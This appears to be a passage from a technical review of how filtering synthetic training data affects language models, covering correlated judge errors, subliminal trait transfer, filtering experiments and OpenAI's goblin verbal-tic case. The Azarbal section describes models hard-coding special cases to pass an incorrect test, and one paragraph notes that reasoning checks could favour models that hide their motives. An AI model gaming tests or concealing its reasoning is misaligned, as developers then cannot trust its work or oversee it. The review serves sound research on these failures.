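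Choosing judges from different providers may not make their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on several preference datasets, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. It proposes ranking samples with a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges known to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and a different kind of model built for making decisions.

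Because leakage is low between distantly related models, a judge from another model family is a reasonable remedy for leaked style. It is a much weaker remedy for misconceptions that most models share. For those, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as a reference answer, the result of running the code, or an expert's review.

Independence can also be a disadvantage. Fein and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the model it trains share a base model. They suggest that a shared style may explain part of this, in which case some of the benefit could come from the reward model's own bias.

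### Good answers from bad reasoning

A gate that checks final answers can classify every sample correctly and still produce a worse student. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed this with GPT-4o-mini on a set of coding problems. Each problem had one incorrect test case among its tests. An honest solution does the task and fails that test, while a hack adds a special case to pass it.

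To collect training data, the researchers gave the model a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that required special cases. The model hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a model judge to remove any remaining hacks. They then checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

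The team then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the student hacked significantly more often than the original model. When the team kept the system prompt in the training data, the hack rate fell. Since the solutions were honest in both cases, the difference came from removing the prompt.

According to the researchers, this happened because the filter removed dishonest answers but not the reasoning that the prompt had encouraged. In the filtered data, the model mentioned the test cases in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as incorrect in 20%. In some traces, it considered adding a special case before writing an honest solution. The student was trained on this data without the prompt, so it learned to reason this way unasked.

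Training only on honest answers could still make a model hack more often if the reasoning kept with those answers focuses on the tests. Suppose that a model focuses on the tests in 10% of its responses and hacks in half of those, so that it hacks in 5% of all responses. Training raises the share of responses that focus on the tests to 50%, because the kept reasoning often discusses them, and lowers the hacking rate within that share to 20%, because all the kept answers are honest. The model now hacks in 10% of all responses.

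In a model that already focused on the tests in 90% of its responses, the same drop in the share of those responses that hack, from half to 20%, would reduce overall hacking from 45% to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the results when the team trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often before the training. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

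The experiment was small, and the paper confirms the result only in this setting and in a multiple-choice version of it. The multiple-choice version needed no judge to identify hacks, so an imperfect filter is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment did not include a student trained on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. The paper also says that the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

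Developers routinely remove the instructions used to generate data before training on it. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, the student learns to follow a safety policy that is no longer in its prompt. The method works because a student can absorb the effect of an instruction it never reads. An instruction with unwanted side effects could pass on those effects in the same way.

A stricter check on the answers would not have helped Azarbal's team, since the answers were already honest. A gate that also checked the reasoning might have helped. One of the researchers expected it to reduce the effect, but the post reports no such test. Such a gate would miss bad motives that a model doesn't write down. If developers used it repeatedly or as a reward, it could also favour models that leave their motives out of their reasoning. Changing the generator's prompt is a more direct remedy,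 because it keeps the unwanted reasoning out of the data.

### Traits that no sample displays

A careful reader could at least have found suspicious passages in Azarbal's data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the data contains no such passages (published in *Nature* in 2026). In their experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes data unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait.

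Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every completion that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining completions, without the animal instruction, and asked it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

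Cloud's team also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original number experiments rejected 23% to 38% of the data. The gate was therefore fairly strict, and every sample it kept did consist of numbers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a biased teacher's preference lies in the order of its numbers or only in how often each one appears. They measured how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. This random data still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order matters more in OLMo. Where frequencies carry the preference, a gate that checks one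 sample at a time cannot detect it, because the signal exists only across the whole dataset.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In a simplified version, teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ_T. One small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

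$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last expression is a sum of squares, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. Removing some prompts removes terms from the sum but cannot make it negative. The result covers only one small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student picks up. If the student has a different base model, its weights respond differently and the guarantee no longer applies.

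Early experiments fitted this explanation, since Cloud's attempts to transfer traits between different models mostly failed. Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model isn't necessary. They trained many students under different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives their results for number data. For the students that beat every control, the last column shows the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

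| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

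Transfer between different models therefore occurs but is usually much weaker. It may be stronger with ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural language.

These results matter most to a developer that trains on its own earlier models' output. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA used an assistant built on one unfinished version of its base model to write data for a later version. Both versions probably came from the same pre-training run, so teacher and student would have started from closely related weights. Tang's team tested this situation on a small scale and found that traits passed between stages of one pre-training run. One early version of Pythia passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to a copy of itself.

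NVIDIA now takes many of its SFT responses from other companies' models, which probably reduces this risk. But it also trains Nemotron 3.5 Super, as the student, to match specialised teachers' token probabilities on text the student writes. In Tang's experiments with this kind of training, the bias transferred more consistently and with less training than through numbers. It also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A filter on the text would have nothing to remove, because the student wrote the text and the teacher's influence is in the probabilities.

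### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

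Tang's team found transfer when it trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so transfer doesn't strictly require LoRA. But that model has only 160 million parameters, and some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models came after long training that also damaged their language ability. It is still unknown whether full fine-tuning of a large assistant on ordinary alignment data passes on traits to any significant degree. Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

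Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as a source of patterned noise that only a closely related model can decode. It points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier studies. Tang's results with random numbers show that this isn't true of every model.

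A stricter filter of the same kind would reduce the effect mainly by leaving less data. In one of Vo's experiments, the teacher mostly answered in words, so few of its completions passed the filter and the student showed no trace of the trait. A generator from an unrelated family is a better remedy, though it brings in its own habits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so even a search for the exact trait could miss what the student learned.

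### Testing the student and recording provenance

A developer can look for these effects in the student instead of in the data. Azarbal's team detected the increase in hacking by giving the student new problems of the same kind. Such a test is more informative with a control student. Tang and colleagues trained one on data from a teacher without the preference, which let them separate the effect of the preference from the effect of the training itself.

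The test must also be run under the conditions in which the student shows the trait. Vo and colleagues gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and passed that preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on filtered numbers from its predecessor. The tenth generation mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers under the system prompt used in training, and in none without that prompt.

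The trait was still present. The team took a tenth-generation student from each of three separate chains of models, calculated the average difference between its activations and the original model's, and added a multiple of that difference to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting and with no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, averaged over the three chains. A developer who tested the student only without the prompt would have wrongly concluded that it had no preference for owls.

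Detecting rare behaviour requires large tests. Vo's team found no owls in 300 answers from the original model, which shows only that the rate is below 1.3%, with 95% confidence. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations would usually not appear in a test of that size.

All these tests depend on knowing what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an inherited trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. It also cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Both methods are new, and researchers developed them on traits they had planted themselves.

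Recording each sample's provenance makes it easier to act on what the tests find. A useful record would name the generator, its base model, the full prompt given to the generator, and the judge that accepted the sample. A developer could then check whether the judge was related to the generator, find samples written under an instruction that was left out of the student's training data, and remove every sample from a generator later found to have a bad trait.

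The record should also cover how the generator was trained, because testing the generator's behaviour isn't enough. Tang's team used short documents to train teacher models to prefer bears. Moving the key statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased, but their student models acquired much less of the preference.

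## Whether filtering improves the trained model

The fourth premise of the argument for relying on a gate is that a student learns what the gate selected. The direct test for a single round of training is to compare a student trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. Few developers publish such a comparison, and NVIDIA's results for each stage of Nemotron-4 include no run without a gate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small models.

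### Two gates and fifteen students

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote about 8,000 question-answer pairs based on 1,500 passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. The researchers planted faults in roughly a fifth of the pairs and recorded which passage each pair came from.

A larger Qwen model judged the answers in both gates. In the hallucination gate, it checked the claims in an answer against the source passage. In the reward gate, it was used in place of a reward model and prompted to rate the answer's quality without seeing the passage.

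The team first tested the gates on FaithDial, a set of 3,507 answers, each labeled as faithful or unfaithful to its source. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of accepted answers that are faithful with the share of faithful answers that the gate accepts.

| Size of judge | Original source shown | Source looked up afterwards | Reward gate, no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.291 |
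| 27 billion | 0.594 | 0.573 | 0.185 |
| 35 billion | 0.614 | 0.590 | 0.184 |

With the largest judge, the gate that saw the original source accepted 64% of the faithful answers, and 59% of the answers it accepted were faithful. For the reward gate, those figures were only 14% and 27%. The reward gate did worse with larger judges, which the researchers attribute to stronger judges applying the quality rubric more strictly. The reward gate wasn't set up to check faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that it judges quality badly. But a general quality score hardly measures faithfulness, so it is a poor way to keep out invented claims.

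Giving the judge some source text produced most of the benefit. Using an exact record of the source added only about 0.02 over looking up a likely passage afterwards, and with the smallest judge it did slightly worse than the lookup.

The study also measured how much the two gates' rejections overlapped. With the 35-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter generator, the hallucination gate alone rejected 8.5% of the pairs, the reward gate alone rejected 36.6%, and both rejected 17.8%. The share of rejected pairs that both gates rejected, known as the Jaccard index, was therefore 0.28. Two unrelated gates with the same rejection rates would have had an index of about 0.22, so passing one gate was a weak predictor of passing the other. The index ranged from 0.23 to 0.32 across all combinations of judge and generator.

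The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of fifteen datasets, one for each combination of generator and selection method. They tested the resulting models on 1,400 new questions and measured the ROUGE-L overlap between each model's answers and reference answers.

| Training data | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.5227 | 0.5577 | 0.5734 |
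| Hallucination gate | 0.5372 | 0.5535 | 0.5761 |
| Reward gate | 0.5368 | 0.5599 | 0.5667 |
| Both gates | 0.5388 | 0.5606 | 0.5764 |
| Both gates, with repairs | 0.5382 | 0.5604 | 0.5585 |

Using both gates raised the score by 0.016 with the smallest generator and by only 0.003 with the other two. Replacing the smallest generator with the largest, without any filter, raised it by 0.051. With the largest generator, using the reward gate alone produced a slightly worse student than using no gate.

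Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the differences between selection methods may be noise. They used only Qwen3 models as generators, judges and students, and checked the hallucination gate's accuracy on a single benchmark. Most students trained on about 3,000 examples, but those in the hallucination-gate condition trained on 5,000. The researchers also note that the noisiest samples had already been removed from every condition, but they don't say whether the planted faults remained in the unfiltered set. If those faults had been removed too, the experiment understates the effect of filtering.

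Another limitation is that faithfulness in the trained students was measured by the textual similarity between an answer and its source passage, so an answer that changes one number in a contract would still score well. Using both gates raised this score by 0.007 with the smallest generator and by 0.001 with the largest.

### Repairing rejected samples

The last row of the table comes from a procedure for rescuing rejected samples. If an answer fails the hallucination gate, the generator tries again at different temperatures (settings that control how random its output is), with a stricter instruction to stay close to the source, or with a new question. If an answer fails the reward gate, the judge identifies its worst quality and a model rewrites the answer once to improve that quality.

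Repair increased the number of accepted samples by 42%, from 14,047 to 19,940. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, the final acceptance rate was 88.5% with repair, compared with 72.2% when the generator retried up to five times. Yet the student trained on this repaired data scored lowest of the five, 0.015 below the student trained on unfiltered data. With the smallest generator, repair gave the best faithfulness score in the study and almost the same ROUGE-L as plain filtering.

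The researchers suggest that repaired samples from a strong generator differ in structure from its normal output. Repeated attempts also give a gate more chances to accept a bad answer. If a gate accepts 10% of bad answers, and its errors on successive attempts are independent, a generator that keeps writing bad answers has a 41% chance of getting one through in five attempts. Repaired samples are therefore likely to include a higher proportion of wrongly accepted answers than samples that passed on the first attempt.

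The paper also reports that, with the largest generator, repair kept out 89.3% of the planted faults, compared with 48.7% for simple retries. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper also says repair accepted 88.5% of all samples while permanently rejecting 29.3% of those without a planted fault. These two rates cannot both be true of the final dataset, because samples without a planted fault made up about four-fifths of the total.

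### A clearer gain in mathematics

Filtering had a larger effect in *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). Qwen3-4B read two example problems, reasoned about how to write a similar one, and produced a new reasoning problem with its answer. The student, the base version of the same model, then trained on these problems with reinforcement learning and was rewarded when its answer matched the synthetic one. A wrong synthetic answer is especially harmful here because training rewards the student for repeating it.

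In the main gate, answer consistency, the model solved each finished problem several times. A problem was kept only if the most common answer matched the one the model had given when it wrote the problem. A second gate kept a problem if at least half of the attempts agreed. A third used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score several responses to each problem, and the lowest score became the problem's score. A confusing problem is likely to produce at least one very bad response, so a high minimum suggests that the problem is sound.

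The table gives the students' average accuracy on three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The last two rows compare datasets of equal size.

| Training data | Number of problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 36.1% |
| Unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of attempts agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| Lowest-reward filter | about 2,400 | 56.2% |
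| Answer consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| Unfiltered, smaller set | 893 | 50.9% |
| Answer consistency, smaller set | 893 | 54.2% |

The student trained on 893 filtered problems did better than the one trained on 5,000 unfiltered ones. Answer consistency raised scores on all four tests, but more than half of the gain came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 72.3%.

These gates may help mainly by removing problems that are ambiguous, impossible or too hard for the student to learn from, rather than by correcting wrong answers. In another experiment, Yu's team replaced the single sampled answer to each problem with the most common answer among several attempts. This should have corrected many wrong answers, but it changed the average by only 0.2 points, up for one set of problems and down for another. Removing problems on which the attempts disagreed then raised the average by 0.9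 points in the first set and 2.9 in the second.

Generating better answers helped more than filtering when the original answers were poor. When the model wrote each problem and its answer without reasoning, the student averaged 42.7%. Filtering for answer consistency kept only 646 of those 5,000 problems and raised the average to 45.1%. With a comparable set of problems, unfiltered but with answers the model had reasoned out, the student averaged 49.5%.

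The gains were smaller for open-ended instructions, which have no answer to check. Yu and colleagues adapted the lowest-reward filter for these instructions because a single threshold for the whole dataset had changed its mix of topics. They generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the one with the highest minimum reward. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on preference pairs built from these prompts, and its average win rate rose from 53.9% to 54.7%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and fell by 1.8 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that estimate which response people would prefer.

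The same filter had a larger effect on prompts from real users, raising the average from 46.8% to 50.7%. Yu's team attributes the difference to the greater noise in human data.

### Errors that did little harm

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that strict filtering made almost no difference. The researchers trained a generative reward model, Mix-GRM, to imitate DeepSeek-V3's written assessments of pairs of responses. People had already labelled the better response in each pair, so the researchers could discard every assessment that reached the wrong verdict.

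Zhang and colleagues trained one student on 9,000 assessments that had passed this check and another on 9,000 unchecked ones. The first scored 70.1% and the second 69.8%. They also report, without figures, that training on everything worked better than aggressive filtering, so they left the gate out of their main experiments. One reason is probably that DeepSeek-V3's assessments were about 87% accurate before any processing, so even a perfect gate would have replaced only about an eighth of the data.

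Later training can also make up for errors that do serious harm at first. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, a program inserted mistakes into the worked solutions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and carried each mistake through the remaining steps. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from 0% to 100%, the student's average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst of the 360 corrupted datasets left the student only 1.8 points behind one that had started from correct solutions.

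The SFT stage was still useful, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 35.0% accuracy. But the student seems to have needed little more from it than the format of a solution. Training first on eight made-up sums, all with wrong answers, led to a final accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after the full set of correct solutions. The researchers suspect that long training on detailed solutions makes a model less likely to explore other approaches.

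After SFT alone, correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer lowered the student's accuracy most, and wrong reasoning followed by the right answer lowered it least. A rule-based check on final answers would remove the first kind of error and miss the second, so in this setting it would catch the more damaging errors. However, the experiment did not test such a gate, and learning bad reasoning may harm the student in ways GSM8K doesn't measure.

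### Reward scores and teaching value

A developer who selects training data with a reward model assumes that higher-scoring examples teach better.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a judge model with 8 billion parameters, tested this claim. Its developers suspected that four of their largest public datasets varied widely in quality, so they scored the examples with an existing reward model. They then trained on each dataset alone, comparing a high-scoring subset with a random subset of the same size (for instance, 20,000 examples each). Selecting by reward worked very well for some datasets and made less difference for others. They used the results to set a threshold for each dataset and to decide which filtered datasets to include.

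Yu and colleagues also got mixed results when they used a reward model to choose the answers to maths problems. When the generator wrote the problems without planning, training on the highest-scoring of several answers instead of a single sampled one raised the student's average from 49.5% to 52.2%. When the generator planned the problems first, the average fell slightly, from 53.4% to 53.2%. Their lowest-reward filter, which uses the same reward model to choose problems, gave more consistent gains, raising the average by 5.0 points without planning and 3.1 points with it.

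If reward scores closely predicted how useful a response is for training, a more accurate reward model should produce a clearly better student model. Zhang and colleagues had five generative reward models each choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 50,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, the student, on each reward model's pairs. The first column of figures gives the reward model's average accuracy on five benchmarks. The others give the student's average score on two tests of instruction following and four of mathematics.

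| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Student, instructions | Student, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2 | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1-Instruct | 70.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE-8B | 75.9 | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM | 79.4 | 12.1 | 46.4 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best student. Its benchmark accuracy was 14 points higher than that of the least accurate one, but its student scored only one point higher in instruction following and 0.8 higher in mathematics. This may be partly because the reward models chose the best and worst of five responses, which even a mediocre reward model can often tell apart. Shinoda also found little difference between students when comparing a 70-billion-parameter reward model with a much smaller one.

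### Why the results differ

Filtering raised accuracy by about four points in Yu's mathematics experiment, because the synthetic answers determined the reward and no later stage could correct errors in them. In the GSM8K experiment, filtering hardly mattered after reinforcement learning, because the errors were in the SFT data and the later reinforcement learning used correct answers. Both results suggest that a developer should apply the strictest gate to the data that defines success in the last stage of training.

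The benefit of a gate also depends on how much it lowers the error rate. If the damage in the GSM8K experiment had been proportional to the number of corrupted solutions, each additional 10% of bad data would have lowered the score after SFT by about three points. A gate that cuts the error rate from 50% to 10% would then raise the score by about 12 points, and one that cuts it from 5% to 1% would raise it by about one point. Zhang's team saw even less benefit than this estimate predicts, so the damage per error varies between tasks. A student model may still learn how to compare two responses from an assessment with the wrong verdict.

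The evidence on generator strength is mixed. In Bhattacharjee's study, filtering helped most with the weakest generator. In Yu's, it helped less when a weaker model supplied the answers, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.1. A likely explanation is that the gates differed in their ability to detect the generator's mistakes. Bhattacharjee's study paired a weak generator with a much larger judge, which could recognise mistakes that the generator could not. Yu's majority voting used the generator's own attempts, and a weak model often repeats the same wrong answer. But Yu's lowest-reward filter used a large reward model and also had mixed effects on the weaker model's data, so this can only be part of the explanation.

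The size of the filtered dataset also affects the comparison. Filtering leaves a developer with less data unless they can easily generate replacements for the rejected samples. Yu and colleagues found that filtering helped with or without replacements. In the Mix-GRM experiments, filtering gave a negligible advantage when the datasets were the same size and did worse when it reduced the amount of data. An experiment that doesn't control for size can therefore make a gate look useless when the real problem is too few examples.

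### Mostly capability, rarely alignment

Nearly all these results concern capability, such as accuracy in mathematics and science, similarity to a reference answer (ROUGE-L), or skill at judging other models' responses (the Mix-GRM benchmarks). AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closer to measuring alignment because they estimate which response a user would prefer, but the judge is another language model, which may reward a confident or flattering answer. Faithfulness to a source is a form of honesty, but Bhattacharjee's team measured it in the student models only through textual similarity.

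Two experiments described earlier measure alignment in students trained on selected data. Gaebler's penalty on sycophancy made the students less sycophantic, which supports the fourth premise for a trait the gate scores directly. But Azarbal's student hacked its tests more often after training only on honest solutions, and students can also pick up traits that none of the kept samples show.

None of these comparisons tested whether a safety filter makes a student refuse harmful requests more reliably, or how many harmless requests it then also refuses. Such effects are also harder to detect than a difference of a few points in mathematics scores, because the behaviour is often rare. If filtering reduced the share of conversations in which a student misleads the user from 5% to 4%, a developer would need to examine about 6,700 conversations from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting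 the difference at the usual significance level. That is nearly five times the 1,400 test questions in the provenance study.

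## Filtered output as training data for the next model

Most experiments on filtering train a student only once, but developers often use a model's output to train its successor. A trait that passes the gate slightly too often can therefore build up from one model to the next. Students may keep acquiring what the gate selected, as the fourth premise requires, but this would be harmful if the gate also selected unwanted traits.

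### A small preference, repeated

Suppose 1% of a generator's responses contain a verbal habit, such as a recurring metaphor. The gate passes 60% of the responses with the habit and 40% of the others. A student model learns to reproduce the kept responses exactly and generates the next batch, which the same gate filters.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of responses with the habit to responses without it. The odds start at 1 to 99, and every round multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5. If s is the habit's share of responses after t rounds, then

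$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.5^t$$

The share of responses with the habit rises from 1% to 1.5% after one round, 7% after five, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen. The increase in the first round would be very hard to notice. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 10 with the habit before the round and about 15 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters, so a much stricter gate that passed 6% and 4% would spread the habit just as fast. The habit can spread even if the gate doesn't score it directly, as long as it correlates with something the gate does reward, such as a playful tone.

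Real training data usually includes text from other sources, which slows the growth. The table shows what happens if every round mixes in human-written responses, 1% of which contain the habit.

| Human share of each round's data | Habit after ten rounds | Level it eventually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 41% |
| One third | 4% | 8% |
| Half | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The change is abrupt because the human data has to offset a 1.5-fold increase in every round, which takes a human share of about a third. With a share of 2%, close to what NVIDIA reported for Nemotron-4, the habit would still end up in 94% of responses.

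A second generator has a similar effect. If it writes half the candidates and its own rate stays at 1%, the habit levels off at about 3%. This stops working if the second generator also learns from the first one's output, which can happen when developers train on each other's public datasets.

Changing the gate helps if the new gate has different biases. If the gate in every second round passed responses with and without the habit equally often, ten rounds would have the same effect as five rounds with the original gate. But a replacement reward model trained on the same preference data may well favour the same habit.

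The example could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a student model shows a trait exactly as often as its training data does. Preference training and reinforcement learning can make a rewarded trait much more common in the student's output than in the data.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that spread across several models. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Using a word often doesn't by itself make it a tic, because some subjects require repeated terms.

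OpenAI first investigated the matter after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include both words in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

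The creature words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. They were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. Still, a third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen that personality.

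OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, though this figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses, they might also have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% of other responses. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

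OpenAI also describes how later training could have reinforced the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some rewarded responses contain creature words, so the model writes those words more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's responses as SFT data, and the resulting model produces the words even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

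### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI found that use of the words rose and was concentrated in Nerdy, and that the reward tended to favour them. It also found that their use rose in parallel without the prompt, and that they appeared in SFT data. These findings make a strong case that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit. The fault therefore began in a reinforcement learning reward, not in a gate on training data.

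The evidence that SFT data carried the habit forward is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report how many of GPT-5.5's SFT examples contained creature words or whether a gate had favoured them. It also doesn't describe a comparison with a model trained without those examples. GPT-5.5 could have acquired some of the habit during its own reinforcement learning, since its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. Reused outputs are a plausible source of the habit, since OpenAI did find creature words in the SFT data, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they contributed.

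OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), users had noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

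The word filter was a rule-based check against a fault that a learned reward had introduced. Such a filter is practical because the habit involves only a few words, although a developer still has to check each one. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Flattery and unjustified confidence have no comparable word list. Somebody also has to notice a habit before writing a rule against it, and in this case that depended on one researcher happening to notice a few mentions of goblins.

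### How far a habit spreads from one prompt

OpenAI's models are closed, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar habit in open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used SFT to make Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B mention goblins, training a separate copy of each under each of 15 system prompts and testing it under the others. They repeated this for sycophancy, reward hacking and brief reasoning, for a total of 120 trained models.

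Their measure of spread is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If the model has learned the behaviour well, a gap near zero means that it appears under almost any prompt. Before training, they also compared the model's internal activations under each prompt with its activations under the default, which has no added system prompt. When a prompt's activations differed more from the default, the trained behaviour tended to stay more closely tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

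Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" therefore spread widely to other prompts, while those trained under a distinctive character often stayed with that character. In one experiment with a playful prompt, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This fits OpenAI's finding that goblins remained heavily concentrated in the Nerdy personality. It also suggests that reusing responses in SFT matters most if a developer pairs them with ordinary prompts. OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's data.

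Earlier training made later habits spread further. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained it again under other prompts. The average gap after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. But the first stage also widened the spread when the second stage taught a different behaviour. A model with a long history of SFT may therefore be less able to confine a new habit to one personality.

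The team also tried to contain the spread by adding a training penalty that keeps a chosen reference persona close to its original form. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, without losing the gains in accuracy.

### Model collapse without a gate

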